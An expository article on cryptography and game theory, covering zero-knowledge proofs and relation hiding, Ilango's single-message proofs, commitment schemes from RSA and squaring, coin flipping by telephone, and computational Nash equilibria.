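Bob is convinced because he knows that he tossed each coin after he received H, which the record doesn't show. Jaramillo regards this as the odd feature of these proofs, because Bob ends up knowing that a statement is true without having anything that proves it. Cryptographers call such a conversation deniable. Deniability covers only records, so if Carol is on the telephone during the conversation and tosses the coins herself, she will be as convinced as Bob.

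### What the verifier can do afterwards

The simulator definition compares records and does not refer directly to knowledge. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) gives an equivalent condition on what the verifier can do, answering a question left open by the 1988 paper on practical knowledge. The 2009 paper treats knowing a fact about the initial situation as being able to generate a witness for it. Roughly, a proof is zero knowledge exactly when any witness that Bob can generate after the conversation is one he could have generated before it, with almost the same probability.

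Wang's full condition uses a relation R among Ann's initial state s, Bob's initial state t and a string y. An efficient algorithm decides whether y counts as a witness. For example, R might hold when y is a relabeling that turns G₀ into G₁. It might also hold when y is the vertex that Ann's own f sends vertex 1 to, so the condition covers partial information about Ann's secret.

Write G(M, m\*, λ) R for "Bob knows that at time m\* he can use M to generate a y satisfying R with probability at least λ". The formula, which must hold at time 0, is:

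(s ∈ R_L(x) ∧ G(M, m\*, λ) R) ⇒ G(M′, 0, λ − ε) R

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The statement, here "G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic" |
| s ∈ R_L(x) | x is true, and Ann's initial state is a witness for it |
| R | Any relation of the kind just described |
| M | A method that gives, for each verifier program V\*, an efficient algorithm that computes a candidate y from what Bob has seen |
| m\* | Any moment during or after the conversation |
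| λ | Any probability from 0 to 1 |
| M′ | A method of the same kind as M, which Bob uses at time 0, before the conversation |
| ε | The loss in probability, which is negligible in the length of x for each V\* |

The system consists of all possible conversations between Ann's program and any probabilistic polynomial-time verifier program. It is relation hiding if for every R and M there are an M′ and an ε that make the formula true throughout the system, for all V\*, λ and m\*. The theorem is that an interactive proof is computationally zero knowledge if and only if this system is relation hiding.

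Suppose the graphs have 1,000 vertices, and before talking to Ann, Bob can't do better than a one-in-a-thousand guess at where f sends vertex 1. If he could name the right vertex half the time after the conversation, relation hiding would imply that he could already name it almost half the time before. He couldn't, so he can't have gained that ability from the conversation.

To prove that zero knowledge implies relation hiding, one builds M′ from M and the simulator. Before the conversation, Bob runs the simulator to get a made-up record and applies M to it. If M did noticeably worse on made-up records than on real ones, one could tell the two apart by running M and checking with R whether the result is a witness. This test is efficient only if R can be checked efficiently.

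The proof that relation hiding implies zero knowledge constructs a simulator. In a simple case, there is a single deterministic test D, and R holds when y is a record that D accepts. After the conversation, Bob can generate such a y by copying out his record, and he succeeds as often as D accepts real records. By relation hiding, he also has a method that generates such a y before the conversation and succeeds almost as often. This method is the simulator for D. The full proof is harder because R must be chosen so that one simulator works against every efficient test.

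M′ may take much longer than M, as long as both run in polynomial time. A conversation may therefore save Bob a lot of work and still count as teaching him nothing. Pass's precise version of zero knowledge avoids this by comparing actual running times.

Halpern, Pass and Raman also give variants of the formula for two related notions, concurrent zero knowledge and proofs of knowledge. In concurrent zero knowledge, the verifier holds many conversations at once. Suppose Bob opens 50 one-round conversations with copies of Ann's program, collects all 50 graphs, and then answers the last one first, letting each answer depend on everything he has seen. If the guess-and-retry simulator guesses wrong about the first conversation, it has to go back to the first graph and simulate the other 49 again. Each extra conversation doubles the expected work, so 50 conversations increase it by a factor of about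 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. The variant for proofs of knowledge concerns what the prover can generate if she convinces the verifier.

### A logic of reasons

*A logic of interactive proofs*, by Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), studies zero knowledge with justification logic, in which formulas express both what an agent knows and why. The formula t :_P α means that the prover knows α for reason t. The term fₜⁿ stands for the verifier's view of a conversation of complexity n in which the prover has evidence t. Completeness means that if the prover has evidence t for α, then, with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ for large enough n, the conversation gives the verifier a reason to believe that the prover knows α. Soundness means that if t is not the prover's evidence for α, this probability is at most 1/nᵏ.

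Their logic cannot express the usual definition of zero knowledge. That would require treating the simulator as another agent and expressing that two pieces of evidence are indistinguishable, but the logic cannot compare pieces of evidence. They instead use a simpler condition, under which a protocol is evidentially zero knowledge if, for statements in L, the verifier has only a negligible probability of coming to know the prover's evidence t.

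This condition is weaker than relation hiding in some respects. A protocol could satisfy it while revealing where f sends half of the vertices, or a different relabeling from G₀ to G₁, since Bob would still not know f itself. Lehnherr and colleagues note that a protocol whose simulated records are almost perfect will meet their condition, but this holds only if Bob couldn't have found the evidence alone. With graphs as small as the four-vertex ones above, he can find f in a minute. The protocol is still zero knowledge, because he could have found f before he met Ann. Relation hiding handles this case correctly because it compares what Bob can do before and after the protocol.

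Jaramillo keeps the simulator and represents its rewinding as an action, in a logic that adds probabilities to a logic of how actions change what agents know. He uses it to analyze a proof that a graph's vertices can be colored with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. He points out that the two papers by Halpern and his coauthors state what zero knowledge requires without working through particular protocols.

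### Why a single message is not enough

A traditional proof is a single message from the prover, and a false statement has no valid proof. Zero-knowledge proofs have neither property, and Goldreich and Oren proved in 1994 that no zero-knowledge proof can have both. Relation hiding gives a quick way to see why.

Suppose Ann's proof is a single message and no false statement has a valid proof (perfect soundness). Once Ann has sent her message, Bob can produce a valid proof by copying it. If the proof were zero knowledge, he could have produced one beforehand with nearly the same probability. He could then decide whether a statement is true by trying to produce a proof and checking it. The check would nearly always succeed if the statement were true and always fail if it were false. So one-message proofs with perfect soundness can be zero knowledge only for statements that Bob could have decided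 without Ann.

This doesn't apply to the graph protocol, because records that pass every check also exist for false statements, and Bob relies on the order of the messages instead. Perfect soundness alone removes the need for a conversation. If Bob's coins can never lead him to accept a false statement, they can't do so when they all come up 0. Ann can therefore assume they do, work out all his messages in advance, and send everything at once.

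One common way around the result is a trusted setup, in which the prover and verifier share a random string from a source they both trust to choose it properly. They then don't need to go back and forth, but they have to agree on the source.

### A simulator that nobody can rule out

Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, keeps the single message and perfect soundness but replaces the simulator with a condition about proofs. The condition can be stated for any logical system in which a computer can check proofs efficiently and every provable statement is true, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof system is effectively zero knowledge to ZFC if every ZFC proof that no simulator exists is longer than any polynomial in the security parameter. There is in fact no simulator, but any ZFC proof of this would be unmanageably long.

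Suppose Ann wants to prove that a logical formula φ is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Many other statements, such as "this Sudoku has a solution", can be rewritten in this form.

The first is a formula ψₙ for each security parameter n. An efficient algorithm generates ψₙ, and no assignment satisfies it, but ZFC has no short proof that ψₙ is unsatisfiable. The formulas correspond to the consistency of another proof system, which connects them to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

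The other ingredient is a non-interactive witness-indistinguishable proof (NIWI), a single message with perfect soundness that doesn't reveal which of several witnesses the prover used. Witness indistinguishability is much weaker than zero knowledge, because the proof may reveal the witness if the statement has only one.

Ann sends a NIWI that "φ is satisfiable or ψₙ is satisfiable", using her own solution to φ. Since ψₙ is not satisfiable and a NIWI never proves anything false, φ must be satisfiable, so Bob can rely on the proof. Now imagine that ψₙ did have a satisfying assignment. Somebody who had it could prove the same either-or statement without a solution to φ, and nobody could tell the result from Ann's message. That person would have a simulator. So anyone who proves that there is no simulator has also proved that ψₙ is unsatisfiable, and ZFC has no short proof of that. (This argument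 uses the security of the NIWI, so Ilango picks formulas that remain hard even when one adds that security to ZFC as an axiom.)

The condition rules out real attacks. Suppose nobody can find solutions from φ alone, but an efficient program could recover them from Ann's messages. If there were a simulator, the program could run on simulated messages and find solutions without Ann, which contradicts the assumption. A demonstration that the program works would therefore be a short proof that there is no simulator. No short proof of that exists, so there is no such program.

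The same reasoning covers every security property that follows from the existence of a simulator and is falsifiable, meaning that one can test whether a given attacker has broken it. Ilango told Scientific American that an insecure system that nobody can prove insecure is "basically secure for all practical purposes".

### Three assumptions

The result depends on three conjectures, one of which is P = BPP. It means that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time any problem that a coin-tossing algorithm can. Ilango needs it because an attack may succeed only with some probability, and a proof that it succeeds has to establish that probability without tossing coins. P = BPP follows from a widely believed claim about the minimum size of circuits for certain problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's October manuscripts include a proof of the corresponding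 statement for algorithms that use very little memory, but he does not mention a proof of P = BPP.

Ilango also assumes that NIWIs exist. Cryptographers can build them in several ways, for example from bilinear groups, which are structures found on certain elliptic curves, or from one-way permutations together with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. The assumption holds if any one of these constructions is secure, so it could still hold even if someone built a large quantum computer, which would break bilinear groups.

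The most unusual assumption is that no optimal proof system exists. A proof system is optimal if its shortest proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is always at most polynomially longer than the shortest proof in any other system. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that no such system exists, and Ilango needs a slightly stronger form of their conjecture. The conjecture supplies the formulas ψₙ. If P equaled NP, an optimal proof system would exist, so proving the conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ.

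Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. On 4 November, Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved. Twenty days later, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. His confidence had been 97 percent before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to test satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables.

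The refutation bears on Ilango's work more directly than this small change suggests. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether formulas in a simple standard form are satisfiable. It takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the record of the algorithm's run proves it, so such proofs can be shorter than many researchers expected. Ilango's basic result needs them only to be longer than every polynomial. His strongest results need lengths of about 2 to the power nᶜ for some c above zero, and c can be small. An exponent such as n/log n grows more slowly than n but still faster than the square root of n, so the refutation by itself contradicts neither requirement.

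Ilango also shows that two of the assumptions are necessary. One is that NIWIs exist, since they are themselves an example of what his theorem guarantees. The other is that optimal proof systems don't exist, which he proves is necessary given a standard kind of one-way function.

### What Ilango keeps and what he gives up

Ilango's proofs hide the witness from anyone who could not have found it alone. His construction is the first to do this in a single message with no setup, using an ordinary efficient prover and verifier. For every falsifiable property of zero knowledge, there is a prover that has it, though the prover may differ from one property to the next. He also conjectures that one specific prover is effectively zero knowledge to ZFC.

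Ilango gives up the simulator, which cryptographers normally use, for example, to construct the ideal-world attacker that the definition of secure computation requires. Applications that use his proofs therefore get only falsifiable guarantees, which protect against testable attacks.

The proof also lacks deniability, because Bob can forward Ann's message to Carol, and it will convince her as it convinced him. In terms of relation hiding, a valid proof of φ is a witness that Bob can generate after the exchange and could not generate before it. This still doesn't give a short proof that there is no simulator, because showing that Bob could not have produced the message alone requires showing that ψₙ is unsatisfiable, and ZFC has no short proof of that.

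Ilango does not consider the loss of deniability significant, because single-message proofs with a trusted setup aren't deniable either. Whether it matters depends on the use. Someone who publishes a proof that a computation is correct wants other people to pass it on. But if Ann uses the proof to show who she is, anyone who receives the message can impersonate her by sending it to someone else. In the graph protocol, Bob's fresh coin tosses prevent this, because an old set of replies will almost certainly not match them.

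## Commitments: hidden from the receiver, fixed for the sender

In the zero-knowledge proofs of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, Ann must fix her answers before she hears Bob's question, without showing them to him. She does this with a commitment scheme, which Damgård and Nielsen's *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* compares to a locked box. Ann writes a value on paper, locks it in a box and gives Bob the box. She can give him the key later. Bob can't see the value until he has the key, and Ann can't change it once he has the box.

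In the digital version, Ann computes a string C from her value and some random digits, and sends C to Bob. To open the commitment, she sends the value and the digits, and Bob checks that they produce C. Ann needs the random digits because, if C depended only on the value, Bob could compute the strings for 0 and 1 and see which one he had received.

*Zero-knowledge for all of NP* (Block, 2026) defines hiding and binding by what a cheat must do to break them. To break hiding, Bob names two values, Ann commits to one chosen by a coin toss, and Bob guesses which. The scheme is hiding if he is right with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount. To break binding, Ann must produce one string C with valid openings to two different values. The scheme is binding if her chance of doing so is negligible. Each property may hold against cheats with unlimited computing power or only against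 polynomially bounded ones. Cryptographers call the stronger kind statistical, or perfect if the cheat gains no advantage at all.

### Cubing and squaring

Arithmetic modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes, gives a scheme of each kind. Damgård and Nielsen's example uses RSA encryption, which raises a number to a fixed power modulo n. Suppose the power is 3 and n is 33, so every number from 0 to 32 has a different cube modulo 33. Ann commits to 1 by choosing a random odd number in this range, or to 0 by choosing a random even one, and sends its cube. If she chooses 7, she sends 13, because 343 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. No other number in the range has that cube, so she can never open 13 as a commitment to 0, however much computing power she has.

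With a realistic n, whose factors only Ann knows, Bob would have to break RSA to find her number. He needs to know only whether it is odd, but that would also require breaking RSA, because cryptographers have shown how to turn any method that guesses "odd" or "even" slightly better than chance into one that finds the whole number.

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) used squares instead, with Bob choosing the primes. Both primes must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The four roots of a square then fall into two pairs. The Jacobi symbol, a quantity anyone can compute quickly without the primes, is +1 for one pair and −1 for the other. Ann's bit is the symbol of the root she chose. With n = 77, the roots of 4 are 2 and 75, whose symbol is −1, and 9 and 68, whose symbol is +1. If Ann sends 4, Bob can compute all four roots but cannot tell which one she started from.

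Ann can change her bit only by finding a root from the other pair, which would give her the factors of n. Bob could cheat by picking primes of the wrong kind, because all four roots might then have the same symbol and he could learn her bit. To prevent this, Blum has Bob send 80 squares, and for each one Ann demands a root with whichever symbol she chooses. If the roots of each square all had the same symbol, Bob would pass this test with probability 2⁻⁸⁰.

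Block presents a zero-knowledge proof, also due to Blum, that uses commitments. Suppose Ann knows a tour of a graph, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. She relabels the vertices at random and, for every pair of them, commits to whether an edge joins them. Bob tosses a coin. On heads, she opens all the commitments and shows him the relabeling, so he can check that it is the right graph. On tails, she opens only the edges of the tour. Binding stops her from changing the graph after she hears the toss, and hiding keeps the rest of it from Bob. Every statement with a short, efficiently checkable proof can be rewritten as a statement about tours. If the commitments are statistically binding, even a prover with unlimited computing power can't prove a false statement this way, and if they are statistically hiding, even a verifier with unlimited computing power can't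 extract the tour.

### Why nobody can have both

No commitment scheme in which two people simply exchange messages is both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. Suppose Ann has sent C as a commitment to 0. If no random digits would open C as 1, Bob can try every possibility and conclude that the value is 0. If some would, Ann can find them and open C as 1. Damgård and Nielsen's argument covers every such protocol, because each person sees everything the other sends. It doesn't apply when the line is noisy or when the parties can spread information among many people, and both properties can hold unconditionally in those settings. The argument doesn't cover quantum messages either, but unconditional commitment is impossible with them for other reasons.

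The same argument works for knowledge. Either Bob implicitly knows the value or Ann implicitly knows how to open the commitment both ways, so players who knew every consequence of what they observed could not make commitments by sending messages.

| | Bob implicitly knows the value | Bob can compute the value | A second opening exists | Ann can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfectly binding (cubes)** | Yes | No | No | No |
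| **Perfectly hiding (squares)** | No | No | Yes | No |

When Bob receives the cube 13, Ann's number is 7 in every state that fits what he has seen. He therefore knows her bit in the possible-worlds sense, although he couldn't compute it if n were large. When he receives the square 4, Ann's number is 2 in some of the states that fit and 9 in others. He doesn't know her bit in either sense, and no later advance in computing will let him work it out.

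Ann's position with the squares is the reverse. Messages that would change her bit exist, namely 9 and 68, and what she has seen determines them. The commitment is binding only because she has no efficient way to compute either number from her 2.

Bob has to choose a fresh n because somebody might already have the factors of any particular n, just as a short program exists that prints the factors of RSA-2048. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) builds this into the definition of binding by allowing the cheating sender any polynomial amount of information prepared in advance, as long as it doesn't depend on the receiver's new random choices.

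*Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2020) measures the difference between what is possible for Ann and what she can do, using entropy, the average amount of randomness in something. A random 100-bit message has 100 bits of entropy. Suppose Ann commits to such a message with a statistically hiding scheme. Given the messages she and the receiver exchanged, all 2¹⁰⁰ values remain almost equally likely, so the real entropy is still almost 100 bits. But once she has committed, she can open the commitment to only one value, so the entropy she can reach, called accessible entropy, is almost zero.

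They also prove a converse, that a big enough gap between real and accessible entropy yields a statistically hiding commitment scheme, and they show that any one-way function f yields such a gap. Consider a program that picks a random x and prints f(x) one bit at a time, followed by x. For simplicity, assume f is one-to-one. Suppose an efficient cheating program could leave each bit of f(x) undecided until it printed that bit, and still finish with a matching x. Anyone could then find the x that f maps to a given y by running the cheating program and rewinding it whenever a bit didn't match y, which takes about two tries per bit. Since f is hard to reverse, no such program exists. Statistically binding schemes also follow from any one-way function, so either kind of commitment needs only the most basic assumption in cryptography.

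### Matching pennies by message

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose 0 or 1. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the choices differ and loses a dollar to him if they match. When they choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins, and each breaks even on average. If they play by message, one of them, say Ann, has to go first. If her message reveals her choice, Bob copies it and wins every time.

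In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) describe a game in which Ann puts her choice in a sealed envelope. Bob then announces his choice, and Ann either opens the envelope or destroys it. Destroying it counts as a loss for her. Bob chooses without knowing Ann's choice, so the game is as fair as the simultaneous one.

Ann then sends a perfectly binding commitment instead of an envelope. No string commits to both 0 and 1, so in the classical analysis Bob has the same information as if Ann had sent her choice in the open, and he always wins, as he did when he had to name a prime factor. A polynomially bounded Bob can't work out her choice from the string. Matching it noticeably more than half the time would break the hiding property, so for him the game is the same as the simultaneous one, up to a negligible difference.

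A perfectly hiding commitment reverses the classical result. Bob learns nothing from the commitment, but if Ann has unlimited computing power, she can wait for his choice and then open her commitment as the other value.

| How Ann sends her choice | Unlimited players | Polynomially bounded players |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | Bob always wins | Bob always wins |
| Sealed envelope | Even | Even |
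| Perfectly binding commitment | Bob always wins | Even |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Ann always wins | Even |

Bob's ignorance also depends on how Ann picks her number. If she always picked one between 1 and 1,000, he could raise all thousand numbers to the required power and see which result matches her string. Halpern and colleagues point out that in a game with computational secrets, unlike an ordinary game, what a player can tell apart depends on the other players' strategies, which complicates the definition of an information set.

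### Tossing a coin by telephone

Blum's paper begins with a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads over the phone and have Ann toss the coin, because he can't check the result she reports. With a commitment scheme, they can settle this over the phone in three steps.

1. Ann commits to a random bit.
2. Bob sends a random bit of his own.
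3. Ann opens her commitment. She gets the car if the bits differ, and Bob gets it if they are the same.

The result is fair if at least one of Ann and Bob chooses a bit at random, because Bob chooses before he can see Ann's bit and Ann can't change hers after she sees his. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) describes this as matching pennies without simultaneous moves.

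Blum planned for disputes by having both parties sign their messages, so that a judge could check them. He used a 160-digit n and assumed that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers couldn't factor it in five years. He also set a five-year limit on lawsuits, because once the factors became known, Ann could show the judge a root from the other pair. In September 2026, Weis factored a 270-digit number. This doesn't affect a toss that the couple settled in 1981, because binding has to last only as long as someone could still dispute the result.

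The protocol has another weakness, unrelated to factoring. After step 2, Ann knows who gets the car but Bob doesn't, so she can hang up if she has lost. Bob is then left with a commitment he can't open, even though hiding and binding both still hold.

To decide who gets the car, the couple can agree that whoever hangs up loses. Gradwohl and colleagues use this rule, and Halpern and colleagues' penalty for destroying the envelope has the same effect. Ann then gains nothing by refusing to finish. Blum's judge can also order the parties to finish.

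Such rules don't help when the honest party needs a fair bit no matter what happens, for example because other people will use it. Suppose Bob tosses a coin alone whenever Ann hangs up. If Ann wants a 1, she hangs up whenever their joint toss gives 0, and Bob ends up with a 1 three quarters of the time. *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) notes that research on secure computation has mostly used this stricter standard, although the looser one suits self-interested players.

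Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol fully meets the stricter standard. In any protocol with r rounds, one party can shift the odds by an amount of order 1/r. A related argument by Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo shows the source of this bias. The probability that the result will be 1, given the messages so far, starts at one half and ends at 0 or 1. At least half the time, some single message changes it by an amount of order 1/√r. The party about to send that message can foresee the jump and quit instead.

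An efficient cheat can't always compute these chances, so a protocol can do better than 1/√r against one. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) describes two protocols. In the first, the parties take the majority of many tosses, which brings the bias down to order 1/√r and needs only one-way functions. The second, by Moran, Naor and Segev, reaches Cleve's limit of 1/r but needs a stronger tool, oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of two messages without the sender learning which. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 rounds leave a bias of about 1 percent with the first protocol and 0.01 percent with the second. Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri also proved that, for any fixed number of rounds, a protocol that improves on 1/√r by more than a certain constant factor would provide a form of key agreement, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret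 over a public line. As far as anyone knows, one-way functions alone don't provide that.

### Committing to a value and committing to act

In game theory, "commitment" means giving up the freedom to act differently later, as a general does by burning the bridges behind the army. Such a commitment works only if the other side sees it in time to react, whereas a cryptographic commitment hides its content until the other side has moved.

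Suppose Bob moves first in the game of cautious and daring moves, and Ann sees his move. If he dares, her best reply is caution, which gives him 3 and her 1. She would like to deter him by promising to answer daring with daring, which would give both of them 0. If she had no other way to answer daring, Bob would do better to be cautious. But if she commits to the promise cryptographically and opens the commitment for Bob to read, this proves only that she wrote the promise before he moved. If he dares anyway, she still gets 1 by backing down and 0 by keeping her promise, so her threat is empty.

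A cryptographic commitment is enough in matching pennies because the rules make the opened value Ann's move and count a refusal to open as a loss. In Block's example of a sealed-bid auction, it isn't enough by itself. If Ann commits to a bid of $100 and wins, she can't then open her commitment as $50, but she can refuse to open it, or open it and not pay. To get the money, the seller needs a deposit or a court, where the opened commitment would be good evidence of her bid.

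## Computational Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies with a perfectly binding commitment, Bob's sensible plan is to pick a bit at random without trying to break the commitment. Nash equilibrium rules this plan out, because he loses nothing by trying to break the commitment and might succeed. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, proposed a definition under which the sensible plan counts as an equilibrium. They needed it to show that a cryptographic protocol can replace a mediator.

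In their setting, the players receive a security parameter n, exchange messages, and then make their moves in an ordinary game whose payoffs don't depend on n. A pair of strategies (σ₁, σ₂) is a computational Nash equilibrium if both strategies run in probabilistic polynomial time and, for all other probabilistic polynomial-time strategies σ′₁ and σ′₂,

u₁(σ′₁, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + negl(n) and u₂(σ₁, σ′₂) ≤ u₂(σ₁, σ₂) + negl(n),

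where negl(n) stands for some negligible function. Nash's condition has no limit on the deviations and no extra term on the right.

### Why the definition needs both changes

Psomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Ann commits to a string of n bits, and Bob tries to guess it. He wins a dollar from her if he is right and loses a dollar otherwise. If Ann uses a sealed envelope, then in the game's only Nash equilibrium both choose their strings at random, and Bob wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

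With a perfectly binding commitment in place of the envelope, a Bob with unlimited computing power always wins, as he does in matching pennies.

Limiting both players to polynomial time prevents this, but the game then has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose n is 100 and Ann's commitment also uses 100 random bits. Bob can pick one string and one set of random bits, compute the commitment they produce, and compare it with Ann's. If they match, he names that string, and otherwise he guesses as before. This test raises his chance of winning, which was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, by about 2⁻²⁰⁰. A thousand tests raise it a thousand times as much, and 1,001 tests raise it slightly more. For any polynomial-time strategy Bob uses, a slightly longer one does better, so he has no best response. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) makes the same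 point about a player who earns a payoff by decrypting a message.

Ignoring negligible gains isn't enough by itself either, because a computationally unlimited Bob gains almost two dollars by breaking the commitment. If we ignore negligible gains and also limit the players to efficient strategies, choosing at random is an equilibrium, because the hiding property guarantees that no efficient attack gains more than a negligible amount.

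| | Every gain counts | Negligible gains don't count |
|---|---|---|
| **Any deviation allowed** | Bob breaks the commitment | Bob breaks the commitment |
| **Only polynomial-time deviations** | Bob can always do slightly better | Choosing at random is an equilibrium |

The new definition applies to a family of games, one for each n. Changing a strategy for finitely many values of n never creates or destroys a computational equilibrium, because changing finitely many values of a function doesn't affect whether it is negligible. The definition therefore gives no guarantee at any particular key size. Such a guarantee requires an estimate of the resources an attack needs at that size.

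A computational equilibrium can fail to be a Nash equilibrium in every game of its family. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, Ann and Bob both see f(x), where f is a one-way function and x is a random string of n bits. If only one of them finds an input that f maps to this value, the other pays that person a dollar. With unlimited computing power, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to find such an input. If they are limited to polynomial time, writing down random strings is a computational equilibrium, because neither can expect to do noticeably better than break even.

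### A race with no equilibrium

Polynomial time does not set a fixed limit on running time, because for every polynomial there is a larger one. As a result, some games have no equilibrium. They resemble the game in which two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, which has no equilibrium because a player who isn't winning can always name a higher number.

Halpern and colleagues imitate this game with puzzles. In the game for n, both players see about log₂ n puzzles. Puzzle i is f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is a random string of i·log₂ n bits, and a player solves it by finding an input that f maps to the same value. Trying every string takes about nⁱ steps for puzzle i. When n is 1,024, there are ten puzzles, with strings of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bits, and trying every string takes about a thousand steps for the first puzzle, a million for the second and a billion for the third.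 Suppose whoever solves more puzzles wins a dollar from the other.

Now suppose Ann and Bob use strategies that both take at most nʳ steps. If f is hard enough to reverse, they will almost never solve any puzzle after number 60r. Either of them could switch to solving the first 60r + 1 puzzles by brute force, which takes about n⁶⁰ʳ⁺² steps. That is much slower but still polynomial, and it wins nearly every time. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, at least one of them makes no profit on average with the original strategies, and that player can gain nearly a dollar by switching. So no pair of polynomial-time strategies is an equilibrium, even if we ignore negligible gains. Players with unlimited computing power do have an equilibrium, in which both solve every puzzle.

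This argument applies only to instances too large for anyone to play. The game needs at least 60r + 1 puzzles, so n must be above 2⁶⁰ even when r is 1. More generally, a contest that rewards extra computation may never reach an equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues compare such a contest to Bitcoin, whose miners keep buying better machines to solve puzzles faster than their competitors.

The abstract assumes only that one-way functions exist, but the theorem needs much stronger ones. It requires that no algorithm running for at most 2^(k/30) steps can invert the one-way function f on k-bit inputs with probability 2^(−k/10) or more.

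A fixed limit on the number of steps doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. Halpern and colleagues let two players, each with T steps, play matching pennies and then print as many characters as they can in their remaining steps. Whoever prints more gets a one-dollar bonus. Choosing a bit takes at least one step, and tossing a coin takes at least one more. In an equilibrium both players must print T − 1 characters, because otherwise one of them could win the bonus or avoid losing it. That leaves no time to toss a coin, so both bits are fixed, and whoever loses at matching pennies would do better to switch bits. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that randomizing takes no steps.

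### Coordinating a punishment in public

Limits on computing can also make equilibria easier to find. When the same people play a game repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can keep them cooperating. The folk theorem states that in an infinitely repeated game, a set of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium if the players can achieve it together and each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

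Repeated games have many equilibria, and there is an efficient method for finding one when there are two players. Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 that with three or more players, the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary one-shot game with one player fewer. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this in general. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) gets around this result by changing two assumptions. Players can remember information from earlier rounds, such as a secret key, and they can deviate only in ways that take polynomial time.

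These changes help because punishment works better when the punishers coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob want to punish Carol in a game where each player picks 0 or 1, and Carol loses a dollar if all three pick the same number. If Ann and Bob toss separate coins, Carol loses with probability 1/4, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees more. If they share one coin toss that Carol can't see, she loses with probability 1/2. Computers can also find a coordinated punishment quickly, because it is the solution of a linear program.

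Ann and Bob, however, can communicate only through their moves in the game, and Carol sees every move. The strategy of Halpern and colleagues uses public-key encryption to keep their messages secret from her.

1. All three repeat a fixed, public sequence of moves, chosen so that their average payoffs are close to those of a correlated equilibrium. Any departure is visible at once.
2. If Carol departs from the sequence, Bob generates a pair of keys and spells out the public one in his moves, with some moves standing for 0 and the others for 1. Ann picks a random seed, encrypts it with Bob's key, and spells out the result in the same way.
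3. Ann and Bob put the seed into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. In every later round they use its output as their shared coin toss.

Carol has seen enough to determine the seed, so she knows it implicitly. If she had unlimited computing power, she could predict every toss and avoid the punishment. If an efficient strategy did noticeably better against these tosses than against truly random ones, it could be used to break either the encryption or the pseudorandom function.

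Carol can still profit while Ann and Bob exchange the seed, but the exchange takes a fixed number of rounds, so this profit hardly matters if the players care nearly as much about later rounds as about the current one. For any polynomial q, Halpern and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds strategies from which no efficient deviation gains more than 1/q(n), provided that the players are patient enough. This guarantee is weaker than one that limits the gain to a negligible amount. Because punishing Carol forever may also hurt Ann and Bob, there is also a version in which the punishment ends.

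### Comparing average results

Computational Nash equilibrium still compares expected payoffs, which can depend heavily on events that almost never happen. Psomas and colleagues therefore propose comparing a player's average payoff from m tries of the prescribed strategy with the average from m tries of a deviation. In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, no deviation tends to give the higher average when m is polynomial in n.

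More exactly, let X be a player's random payoff from the prescribed strategy and Y the payoff from a deviation. X dominates Y if for every c ≥ 1 there is a larger constant d such that, for all large enough n and m = nᵈ independent plays of each,

Pr[average of Y ≥ average of X] − Pr[average of X ≥ average of Y] < 1/nᶜ.

In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff dominates the payoff from every deviation.

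The number of plays has to be able to grow. A ticket that pays $1,000 one time in a hundred is worth ten dollars on average, but in a single play it pays less than a certain dollar 99 percent of the time. Over 10,000 plays, the ticket almost certainly pays more in total. In a fixed game with bounded payoffs, any difference between two expected payoffs becomes apparent after enough plays. For such games, Psomas and colleagues prove that the pseudo-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

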